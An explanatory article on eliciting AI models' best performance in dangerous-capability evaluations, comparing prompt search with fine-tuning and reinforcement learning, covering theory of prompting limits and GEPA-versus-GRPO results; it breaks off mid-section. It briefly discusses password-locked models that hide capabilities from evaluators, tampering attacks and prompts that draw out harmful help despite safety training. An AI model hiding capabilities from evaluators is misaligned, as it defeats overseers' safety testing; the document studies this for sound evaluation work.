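# Prompt search as a substitute for fine-tuning when testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

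## What elicitation measures, and the two places to search

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network or troubleshooting work with a pathogen. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations, mostly before a model's release, and companies use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs. Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. Safety depends on what a determined user could get out of the model, so testers want its best performance on the task. Getting the model to perform at its best is called elicitation.

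In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, lists common techniques, all of which leave the model itself unchanged. Testers write prompts that encourage planning, give the model tools such as a command line, pick the best of several answers, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They also build scaffolds, the programs around a model that give it tools, memory and repeated attempts. AISI cites research estimating that the gains are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

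A low score can mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the tester asked badly, and the score alone doesn't show which. METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, separates "spurious" failures from "real" ones in its guidelines for evaluators. A failure is spurious if a bug cut off the task instructions, if the model refused on ethical grounds, or if it submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. It is real if the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept and nobody sees an obvious fix. As a rule of thumb, an attentive person with no expertise in the field should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure. METR had not tested these categories experimentally and describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses. The categories also help less when a model gives mediocre answers with no visible fault. The tester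 then has to search for something that gets better answers, and there are two places to search.

### Inputs and weights

A language model's output depends on its input and its weights. The input is text from the user and the scaffold, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output.

Input-space search looks for inputs that raise the score without changing the model's weights. The simplest such input is a text prompt, which is made of ordinary tokens and might contain instructions, a role to play, or a worked example or two. A person can write the prompt by hand. In prompt optimization, a program proposes variants, scores each on practice questions and keeps the best.

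A model converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, by looking it up in a table. Text prompts can use only the vectors in that table, but a soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors, placed before the input, whose numbers can take any value. Gradient descent finds these values by repeatedly computing which small change to each number would improve the model's answers and then making that change. The same procedure trains a model's weights, but here it changes only the inserted vectors.

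Weight training changes the model's parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the tester collects example answers, and gradient descent adjusts the weights until the model tends to produce similar answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score attempts, not example answers. The model tries each task many times, and training makes the highly scored outputs more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common variety of RL, scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question.

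Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so testers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$, adds the product of two thin matrices to give $W + BA$, and trains only $B$ and $A$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. LoRA still counts as weight training because it changes the model's effective weights.

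### Why outside testers often have only the inputs

These methods need different kinds of access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, which is all a text prompt requires. Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each token, and in this scheme it includes fine-tuning on the tester's own data. White-box access lets the tester see the gradients and choose what the training optimizes.

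Tuning a soft prompt doesn't change the model's weights, yet it requires gradients, so it counts as white-box access, a deeper level than ordinary fine-tuning needs. This is partly because a company can accept a file of example answers from outsiders and run the fine-tuning on its own servers. In principle, it could tune soft prompts for them in the same way.

Companies have reasons to give outside testers only black-box access. Token probabilities can be enough for an outsider to work out parts of a model's architecture, and gradients might help someone reconstruct its weights. A tester who fine-tunes a model may also learn a working method for bypassing its safeguards, which could leak. Arranging safe access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with controlled interfaces and the legal safeguards that other industries use, but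 practice has lagged. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week, which is enough for basic prompting but rarely for much else. The European Union considers 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations.

Outside evaluators may be getting more access. In September 2026, frontier companies committed to giving them access like an employee's. Apollo Research (2026) welcomed the commitment in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* but warned that its effect would depend on how companies carried it out. Apollo has a stake in the matter because it tests models for the companies. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement gave them less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

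### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

"The model can do it" has more than one meaning, and Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, offer terms that separate them. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt. The capability is hidden from an evaluator if such a prompt exists and the evaluator does not know it. Hiddenness is therefore relative to a person. A skill can be hidden from an outside tester and familiar to a user who stumbled on the right phrasing. (Greenblatt and colleagues built models with this property on purpose, by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.)

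A "reasonable" prompt must not itself supply the skill. If the task is to translate single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not, because the model then only has to look up the translations.

Many prompts fall between those two, such as a page of advice that an optimizer has distilled from hundreds of practice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues call their account informal and give no rule for such cases. METR's guidelines contain a usable approximation. A failure from missing knowledge is spurious if adding the same text to every prompt would fix it (today's date, for example, or how the tools work), and real if each task needs its own hint. Even so, someone should read the winning prompt after an automatic search to check whether the optimizer has added subject knowledge to it.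 Nobody can do this with a soft prompt, because its vectors need not correspond to words.

The definition covers only what a user could extract through inputs, and deliberately leaves out abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out. Those abilities matter just as much for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Weight training also has the dictionary problem, in a form that is harder to inspect. If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 30 to 60 on some test, the training may have revealed a skill that was already there or taught the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that with ordinary models it is often unclear which has happened. The starting score doesn't help, because a latent skill and an absent one can look identical before training, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning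 Generalizable Predictors*.

Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much information the training had to supply. Go through the training examples one at a time. Before the model trains on an example, record how badly it predicts the correct answer, in bits: a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, a surprise costs a lot. Then subtract the average cost that the finished model still incurs on fresh examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length:

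$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ under the weights $\theta_{i-1}$, before training on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average loss under the final weights. If the skill was latent, the total stays small relative to the improvement, and each further example adds less. If the training teaches the skill, the total is large, and the amount each example adds may rise for a while as the model learns to combine the parts of the skill.

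When a capability is latent, a single example can be enough to elicit it. A model that can already add might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". One example shows it which kind of reply the tester wants.

Experiments are consistent with this. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that applies the measure to several model families, found that reaching comparable performance takes orders of magnitude less information through elicitation than through teaching. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred 32-bit numbers hold 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That seems too little to teach a subject, so most of the gain must come from what the model could already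 do.

None of this reliably distinguishes revealing a capability from teaching one in a single evaluation. Many gains are presumably a mixture of both. The measure also depends on the training algorithm and requires a training run, which a tester who can change only the model's inputs cannot perform.

### The recovered share

To ask how far prompting can stand in for weight training, one needs a common scale. The recovered share is the gain from input-space search divided by the gain from weight training, both measured from the same starting score:

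$$R = \frac{S_{\text{prompt}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{weights}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

In an invented example, a model starts at 30, prompt search raises it to 40, and weight training raises it to 60. Then $R = 10/30$, so prompt search achieved one third of the gain from weight training. An $R$ of 1 would mean that prompt search did as well as weight training.

The ratio is easy to misread when weight training barely moves the score, because the denominator is then close to zero and $R$ can be almost anything. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a case close to this. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially scored 0.70 on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The best input search raised the score to 0.75, and the best tampering method, which could alter either the weights or the model's internal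 activations, raised it to 0.71. Treating the tampering score as $S_{\text{weights}}$ gives an $R$ of 5, but rounding alone means the true ratio could be anything from 2.5 upward. The model probably had little left to elicit on this test by either route.

Weight training can also lower a score. If it lowers the invented model's score from 30 to 25 while prompting raises it to 40, $R$ is −2, which looks wrong. If prompting instead lowers the score to 28, $R$ is 0.4, which looks like a partial recovery but is meaningless because both methods lowered the score.

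A badly run training comparison causes a subtler problem, because it makes the prompts look better than they are. If the tester picks poor example answers and training raises the score only to 45, where a competent run would have reached 60, $R$ doubles from one third to two thirds even though the prompts are no better. Such failures happen easily, because supervised fine-tuning may not generalize from the available examples, and RL doesn't work if the model never produces a good answer to reinforce. Training can also make $R$ too low by teaching the model new skills. If the model in the example had only enough skill to score 40 and training taught it the rest, prompt search found everything there was to find, but $R$ is still one third.

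$R$ also depends on the starting prompt. If the tester had started with a decent prompt that scored 38, the same endpoints of 40 and 60 would give an $R$ of about 0.09. Testers should therefore always report the three raw scores with the ratio.

### Why every search gives a lower bound

The best score that any search finds is a lower bound on what the model can do. If one prompt scores 40, the best possible prompt scores at least 40 and may score far more. No search can try every prompt. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ such strings, and useful prompts are often much longer.

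The bound holds only if the score is accurate, and picking the best of many noisy results inflates it. On a 100-question test, a model with a true success rate of 30% will typically score four or five points too high or too low. If a tester tries 200 prompts that all have this true rate, and their errors are independent, the best score will usually be in the low 40s, so the 40 in the example above could be pure chance. Retesting the winning prompt on new questions removes most of this error. After weight training, the bound applies to what someone able to train the model could get from it, so a score of 60 may exceed anything the original weights would have produced.

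Later searches do raise the bound in practice. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note numerous cases in which people drew out latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after release. Besides better prompts, larger token budgets can also reveal capabilities. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI varied how many tokens a model could spend on each task and found that about 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow cybersecurity problems were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One of its larger exercises was a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

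## What theory says a prompt can and cannot do

A prompt search gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and theorists have only partial answers about how much higher a perfect search could get. Some treat a language model as a statistical predictor and work out what a prompt can make it predict. Others study which functions a prompt can make it compute. Both groups prove their results for models far simpler than any an evaluator would test, so the results may not hold for full-size models.

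### A prompt as evidence about the task

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in many kinds of text, such as recipes, court judgments and chess commentary. To predict well, it has to infer from the text so far which kind it is predicting. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) builds a theory of prompting on this observation.

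Call each kind of source a task, $\tau$. Suppose that pretraining repeatedly picks a task with probability $P(\tau)$ and then draws a sequence of tokens from it. The predictor with the lowest average error on such data is a Bayesian one. It starts from $P(\tau)$ as its prior, shifts weight towards the tasks that fit the tokens so far, and averages the tasks' predictions using those weights:

$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

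The weights $P(\tau \mid x_{<n})$ are the posterior over tasks. A neural network approximates this predictor if it is expressive enough and its training converges. A prompt adds tokens to $x_{<n}$ and so changes the posterior, but it cannot give weight to a task that had none in the prior.

In theory, for any single target task to which pretraining gave some probability, there is always a text prompt that makes the ideal predictor nearly optimal, provided the prompt can be long enough. The predictor then predicts the task's sequences almost as well as one that knew the task from the start.

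Even the best prompt may fail to make a model perform a mixture of tasks, although pretraining covered every one of them, because prompts tend to concentrate the posterior on a single task. It will also fail on a task that pretraining gave no weight if the task needs behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task.

### One coin and two coins

Genewein and colleagues tested this on coin flips, where they could compute the ideal predictor exactly. They trained a one-layer Transformer (the network design behind most language models) and an LSTM (an older design that carries a running state from token to token) on sequences of 100 flips. For each sequence, they drew the coin's bias (its probability of heads) uniformly between 0 and 1. The ideal predictor for such data follows Laplace's rule, which gives the next flip a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ of landing heads after $k$ heads in $n$ flips.

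The first target was a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. With only two tokens, heads and tails, there are 64 text prompts of length 6. The researchers tried all of them, and none reached the optimum. For the ideal predictor, the best of the 64 contains one head and five tails, which gives a forecast of 2/8, or 0.25. Six flips are also weak evidence, so later flips keep changing the forecast considerably. The positive result holds for this coin, but it needs a longer prompt. A prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads would give a forecast of 21/102, about 0.206, and later flips would barely change it.

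Soft prompts of length 6 did reach the optimum on both networks. Each vector had 128 adjustable numbers and did not have to correspond to heads or tails, so gradient descent could push the network into internal states that no six flips would produce. The researchers tuned the prompts on sequences of 50 flips, and performance was only slightly worse on sequences of 200.

For the second target, each sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. The best predictor starts at 0.5 and soon moves close to 0.2 or 0.8. After seven heads and three tails, the odds are $4^4$, or 256 to 1, in favour of the 0.8 coin, and the forecast is about 0.80. Laplace's rule gives 8/12, about 0.67, because it allows for every possible bias. No prompt of either kind reached the optimum. Soft prompts helped somewhat, and lengthening them to 25 vectors made little further difference.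 Training all the weights reached the optimum, as did LoRA on the Transformer.

To act like the two-coin predictor, the ideal predictor would need a posterior with one peak at 0.2 and another at 0.8. Starting from the uniform prior, a prompt with $k$ heads in $L$ flips gives

$$P(\tau \mid \text{prompt}) \propto \tau^{k}(1-\tau)^{L-k}$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is $k\log\tau + (L-k)\log(1-\tau)$, and its second derivative is

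$$-\frac{k}{\tau^2} - \frac{L-k}{(1-\tau)^2}$$

This is negative for every $\tau$ between 0 and 1, so the curve bends downwards and can have only one peak, at $k/L$. A prompt with three heads and three tails puts that peak at 0.5, which is neither coin's bias. A longer prompt makes this worse by narrowing the peak, since the posterior's variance is at most $1/(4L)$. One exception would be if pretraining had used only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, because a balanced prompt would then favour neither. Genewein and colleagues consider such cases rare and somewhat artificial.

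The proof covers only text prompts. A soft prompt is not a sequence of flips, so the Bayesian theory does not define a posterior for it. The failure of soft prompts on the two coins is an experimental finding about two small networks.

The limit on mixtures is probably the less serious one for evaluators, because they can test two skills with two prompts. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar remedy for coins, which is to combine several prompted predictors that each handle one bias. There is no such workaround for a task that is new to the model.

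### Selecting a skill and adding one

The inner workings of a Transformer give another reason to expect trouble with new tasks. At each position in the text, a layer computes a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones. The weights, called attention, sum to one. A vector inserted at the front takes a share of the attention and scales down the rest equally. If a word gave attention of 0.6 and 0.4 to two earlier words and the inserted vector takes half, those become 0.3 and 0.2, and the ratio between them is unchanged. The layer's output at position $i$ changes from $t_i$ to

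$$t_i' = a_i v + (1 - a_i)\, t_i$$

where $a_i$ is the share that the inserted vector takes and $v$ is a vector that does not depend on the rest of the text. Weight training can change the ratio itself.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives this for prefix-tuning, which inserts tuned vectors at every layer, not just at the input. Prefix-tuning can do anything a soft prompt can, and a soft prompt can do anything a text prompt of the same length can, so a limit on prefix-tuning also applies to the other two.

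They then trained small Transformers on lists of digits. One had learned four tasks in equal measure: sorting upwards, sorting downwards, adding one to every digit, and adding two. Without a prefix, its output followed one of them at random, and it scored 22–25% on each. A tuned prefix of one vector per layer raised its score on each task to at least 90%. With a prefix, a deeper model also scored 93% on sorting upwards and then adding one, a combination that was not in its training.

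But prefixes failed on tasks that needed something new. Petrov and colleagues took a one-layer model that could only sort in ascending order and trained all its weights to sort in descending order. It reached 85% accuracy, compared with 0% when they trained only a prefix. On a second task, replacing each digit in a list with the number of times it occurs there, LoRA reached 92% and a prefix with exactly as many trainable parameters scored 0%. The recovered share is zero on both tasks, and at least on the counting task, a shortage of parameters cannot be the reason.

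When prefix-tuning fails on a task, Petrov and colleagues' conclusion that the model probably lacks one of the skills the task needs is too strong for a large model. The formula above applies within a single layer, but a prefix also changes that layer's output and so the attention in the next layer. Petrov and colleagues show that these effects become more complex with depth. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) challenges their explanation directly, reporting that in experiments on large language models, prefixes changed attention patterns markedly and still performed badly. The findings may be compatible, because a long prefix can take most of the attention without altering the ratios among the other words. But if prefixes perform badly for a reason other than the one Petrov and colleagues give, a failed prefix is poor evidence of a missing skill.

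The argument works better in the other direction. As Petrov and colleagues point out, if prompts mostly select skills, then a text prompt that gets harmful help out of a safety-trained model shows that the training masked the skill rather than removing it.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove a stricter limit for one-layer Transformers in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*. They construct a dataset of two examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit. Both inputs end in the same token but need different outputs there. The prompt pushes the output at that token in the same direction in both examples, and only the strength of the push differs. They choose the rest of the inputs so that no single direction works for both. In their experiment, lengthening the prompt stopped helping after a certain point, while a small LoRA update fitted both examples almost perfectly.

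For deeper networks, the paper proves a limit only when the prompt's vectors stay below a certain size and every layer shrinks the differences between its inputs. It leaves a multi-layer version of the two-example result to future work. The proofs do not rule out a good soft prompt for a deep model when these conditions are not met.

### Prompts that bring the skill with them

Other theorems seem to contradict these limits, because they show that some fixed Transformer can do anything with the right prompt. Wang and colleagues prove one of these too. They round inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions, and then build a network that contains them all. The soft prompt selects which function the network computes.

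In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result for text prompts. They construct a single Transformer that, given the right prompt, can compute any function a computer can. The prompt is a program made of very simple instructions, such as moving along a tape, writing a 0 or a 1, or jumping to another instruction if the current cell holds a 1. The Transformer carries out the program, writing down each step. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and allows as many steps as the program needs.

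These results do not conflict with the limits above, because each depends on a network built for the purpose, and pretraining is not guaranteed to produce anything similar. Qiu and colleagues chose weights that made their network run programs, and Wang and colleagues chose weights that made theirs look up functions. The network in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) was also specially constructed, with eight layers.

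Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a one-layer Transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate a wide class of continuous functions, given the right soft prompt. Each vector in the prompt stores one input and the function's value there. Attention averages the stored values, giving the most weight to those whose inputs are close to the query, so the prompt acts as a lookup table that interpolates between its entries. With $n$ vectors, the error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the input space and $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how smooth the function is. For $d = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$, this rate is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the error bound takes 64 times as many vectors.

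Genewein and colleagues similarly found in experiments that a soft prompt of six vectors brought an untrained Transformer close to the optimum for the two-coin mixture, although performance fell quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. The same method did almost nothing for an untrained LSTM.

An untrained network has no skills to reveal. A soft prompt that works is therefore not proof that the model already had the skill, just as pasting in a dictionary does not show that a model knows French. A prompt's size gives some idea of how much of the skill it could supply. A soft prompt of twenty vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, contains 81,920 numbers, more than the small LoRA update described earlier. Twenty text tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry at most 332 bits, about 42 bytes. A text prompt that short cannot contain the answers to hundreds of varied questions, even if it improves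 the model's answers to them.

Text prompts also have limits that soft prompts do not, because they carry so little information. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some sets of questions, no fixed Transformer can produce every possible set of answers from text prompts of reasonable length. It also proves that a prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the model's average error per token.

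The result about short prompts is less of a problem for evaluators than it sounds. Yu and colleagues measure error by giving the model the correct answer up to each token and scoring its prediction of the next one. A short instruction may affect only the first few tokens, for example by turning a refusal into an attempt. This barely changes the average error, but when the model writes the answer itself, everything afterwards depends on those first tokens. The theorem also applies only to answers above some length, which depends on the model and could be enormous.

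### A good prompt can exist without anyone finding it

The positive theorems establish that a suitable prompt exists, but they don't provide a practical way to find it in a model that nobody designed for the purpose. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a good text prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Checking a proposed prompt is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions. For any instance of 3-SAT, they construct a Transformer that has a good prompt exactly when the instance has a solution.

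This result covers the worst case, and those Transformers were constructed only to encode puzzles. Prompts for a trained language model may be much easier to find. Still, the theorem means we should not expect a search method that is both fast and guaranteed to work on every model.

Wenliang and colleagues studied how hard the search is in models small enough to try every prompt. In one case, pretraining used two coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.7, and the target was the 0.7 coin. The best prompt is all heads, rather than the more obvious sequence with about 70% heads, because each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 3.5 and each tail multiplies them by 0.375. Ten heads give odds of about 276,000 to 1, while seven heads and three tails give about 340 to 1. Working out the best prompt requires knowing which coins pretraining used.

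In practice, a searcher scores prompts on a limited sample of data, so the top-scoring prompt is often not the true best one. For the Transformer with prompts of up to ten flips, the search remained unreliable even with large samples, because many prompts scored almost the same and chance differences in the sample decided which came first. These near-ties matter little to an evaluator, who doesn't necessarily need the best prompt, only one that scores high. They are mainly a problem for people who want to explain why a prompt works.

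They also found that as they gradually raised the limit on prompt length, the best prompt sometimes stayed short for a while and then suddenly became much longer. An evaluator who stops because slightly longer prompts bring no gain could miss a much longer prompt that works better.

Expert demonstrations also made worse prompts than one might expect. Wenliang and colleagues trained predictors on records of players of varying skill, who repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each prompt showed eight plays and their results, and the aim was to make the predictor play a new game as well as possible. The predictor earned less with demonstrations by the most skilled player than with the best of the 65,536 possible prompts. It also earned less than with a handmade prompt in which the player stuck to one machine and never explored. This experiment is closer to a capability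 evaluation than the coin flips are, because it measures winnings rather than prediction error. Evaluators often put expert examples in their prompts, and doing so here would have understated what the predictor could do.

Wenliang and colleagues also ran a small check on real language models, GPT-2 and Gemma-3, using film reviews. When the search scored candidate prompts on 250 reviews, it seldom picked the best one, and it needed about 1,700 reviews to do so half the time. This setup is very different from a frontier model on a hard task, and the group makes no definite claims about frontier models.

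Someone who finds a high-scoring prompt still has to show that the score holds on new questions. Yu and colleagues give a bound that holds for every prompt up to a given length at once. For 20-token prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound requires roughly 195,000 practice questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no prompt's practice score is more than 10 percentage points off. A standard inequality shows that retesting only the winning prompt gives the same assurance about its score with about 185 fresh questions.

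The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues are a practical example of a good prompt that exists and stays unfound.

### What counts as new for a large model

Of these limits, the one on new tasks matters most for dangerous capabilities and is the hardest to apply. Genewein and colleagues do not count a coin bias as new just because it was absent from pretraining, since the model had plenty of practice with similar coins. For a model that had only sorted and added, sorting and then adding one was not new in this sense either, but counting repeated digits was. Counting repeated digits would hardly be new to a model trained on a large part of the internet.

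Outsiders rarely know what a frontier model's training data contained. Even the company that trained it has a collection of documents, not a list of tasks, so nobody can look up whether finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program is a new task or a combination of familiar ones. An evaluator could call a task new because no prompt has worked, but then the theory doesn't explain the failure, since it could also come from a poor search.

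Genewein and colleagues describe their experiments as educational and list several reasons large models may depart from the Bayesian ideal, including limited data and imperfect training, though they expect better models to come closer to it. The theory is also about prediction, whereas evaluators want the highest score. If the best human work in the training data is mediocre, there is no obvious reason to expect a model that predicts the data perfectly to do better when prompted for expert work. RL rewards good results whether or not they resemble the training data, so it may be able to improve performance beyond what prompting can achieve. Most models that evaluators test have already had some RL after pretraining, and the coin experiments and those of Wenliang and colleagues reveal little about how that changes what prompts can do.

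A richer set of pretraining tasks also weakens the limits. In the extreme case, the prior covers every process that a computer program could generate. Genewein and colleagues show that text prompts can then bring the predictor arbitrarily close to any computable target, including the two-coin mixture. Their prompts are increasingly long samples from the target, and may have to be extremely long. Whether a short prompt could do the same is an open problem.

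## Optimized text prompts compared with reinforcement learning

Theory does not settle how much a good prompt can achieve with a real language model, so researchers have compared prompt search with RL on the same model and task, with conflicting results. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison, introduced a prompt optimizer of the same name and reported that it beat GRPO, an RL method, by about 6 points on average over six benchmarks. If that result held generally, evaluators who cannot train a model would lose little by optimizing its prompts instead. But a 2026 paper with two of the same authors found that RL performed much better than prompt optimization.

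### How GEPA searches for a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, needs a simple starting prompt and two sets of practice questions. It learns from the feedback set and uses the validation set only to score prompts. It keeps a pool of prompts, at first containing only the starting one, and repeats these steps until its budget runs out:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the model with it on a few questions from the feedback set (three in these experiments). Save the model's reasoning, any tool output, the scores, and any comments from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error messages.
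3. Show all of this to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
4. Try the new prompt on the same questions, and discard it unless the score improves.
5. If it does improve, add the new prompt to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

When the search ends, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. If a system calls a model several times per question, with a different prompt for each call, GEPA rewrites the prompts one at a time, in rotation.

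Always choosing the best prompt so far in step 1 tends to trap the search, which then spends the rest of its budget refining one idea. GEPA instead keeps as candidates the prompts that are best on at least one validation question. Suppose that prompt A solves only the first of three questions, B solves the second and third, and C solves only the third. GEPA drops C as a parent because B does at least as well on every question and better on one. It then picks B twice as often as A, because B leads on two questions and A on one. A search that always built on the top scorer would never return to A and would lose whatever made A work on the first question.

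On four of the benchmarks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.44 points. Always choosing the top scorer gained 6.05, and keeping a shortlist of the top four gained 5.11.

### The results on six benchmarks

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six benchmarks, using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer tests whether a system can find all the articles it would need to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model can follow awkward formatting rules. In PUPA, the model gets help from an outside model and must avoid leaking the user's private details. The other two are mathematics tests. On each benchmark, GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts at a question), and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

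They also tested MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimizer before GEPA. It generates 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of worked examples for each prompt in the system, then uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the next combination to try. Its budget was within about 10% of GEPA's. The last column below gives GEPA's recovered share.

| Benchmark | Start | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GRPO | Recovered share |
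|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 43.33 | 20 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 38.67 | 5.1 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 86.66 | 1.9 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 35.88 | −1.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 51.26 | 1.3 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 38.00 | 0.44 |
| Average | 45.23 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 48.91 | 2.6 |

GEPA raised scores by an average of 9.62 points and GRPO by 3.68, but the two retrieval benchmarks, HotpotQA and HoVer, account for more than 90% of GEPA's total lead.

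On HotpotQA, the recovered share of 20 is not meaningful because it divides GEPA's 20-point gain by GRPO's gain of one point, which is only three of the 300 test questions. If GRPO had answered three more correctly, the share would have halved. The result does show that this GRPO run scored at least 19 points below what the same model could reach with a better prompt, so its score is a poor estimate of what weight training could achieve. The share on IFBench is negative because GRPO lowered the score.

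AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition problems, is the only benchmark on which RL did better. GEPA gained 4.67 points and GRPO gained 10.67, so GEPA recovered about 44% of GRPO's gain. The model tried each problem five times, so GEPA's gain is 7 more correct answers out of 150 and GRPO's is 16. Chance alone can easily move such a score by three or four points, so the 44% is very rough.

The share also depends heavily on the optimizer. MIPROv2 lowered the AIME score to 20.00, and an evaluator who had tried only that optimizer might have concluded that prompts do not help in mathematics. Even a variant of GEPA that merges promising prompts scored 28.23 on IFBench, below the starting score. The IFBench test uses formatting rules that do not appear in the practice questions, so a prompt that does well in practice can do badly on the test.

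### What worked in GEPA's favour

GEPA had more information to learn from than GRPO. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the scoring program listed the relevant articles that the system had not yet found. On IFBench it listed the rules that the answer had broken, and on PUPA it split the score into quality and privacy. GRPO received one number per attempt. This is normal because standard GRPO does not use comments, but it means that the two methods differed in the feedback they received as well as in whether they changed the prompt or the model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues describe no itemised comments for the mathematics tests, where GEPA lost on one and led by less than a point on the other. An evaluator who has only pass-or-fail results should probably expect smaller gains from this kind of prompt search.

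The starting prompts also left a lot of room for improvement. Four of the six benchmarks used pipelines with several model calls. In the HotpotQA pipeline, the starting prompt for the second search named the inputs and the output but not the step's purpose. GEPA added that the first search had already used the original question and that the new query should look for what was still missing. A competent tester would have included this from the start, so part of the 20-point gain comes only from fixing a bad prompt.

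The RL was fairly light. Agrawal and colleagues stopped at 24,000 rollouts and note that other projects have used up to hundreds of thousands. They also trained with LoRA rather than adjusting every weight, which might have limited GRPO's performance. To check, they trained all the weights on a simplified HoVer task with only two searches, and GEPA's lead was about as large as before. LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain the result on that task, but the check covers only one benchmark and doesn't address the length of training.

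### Longer training puts reinforcement learning ahead

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, who include GEPA's first author, Lakshya Agrawal, ran RL for much longer in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026). They state that prompt optimization "cannot by itself typically match the performance gains" from updating the weights.

Their tasks were CodeIO, in which the model predicts what a Python function returns, HoVer-hard, in which it writes one search query to find the articles still missing, and competition mathematics. Scores were often still creeping up when a training run stopped, so they fitted a curve to estimate where each run would level off:

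$$s(C) = s_0 + \frac{A - s_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

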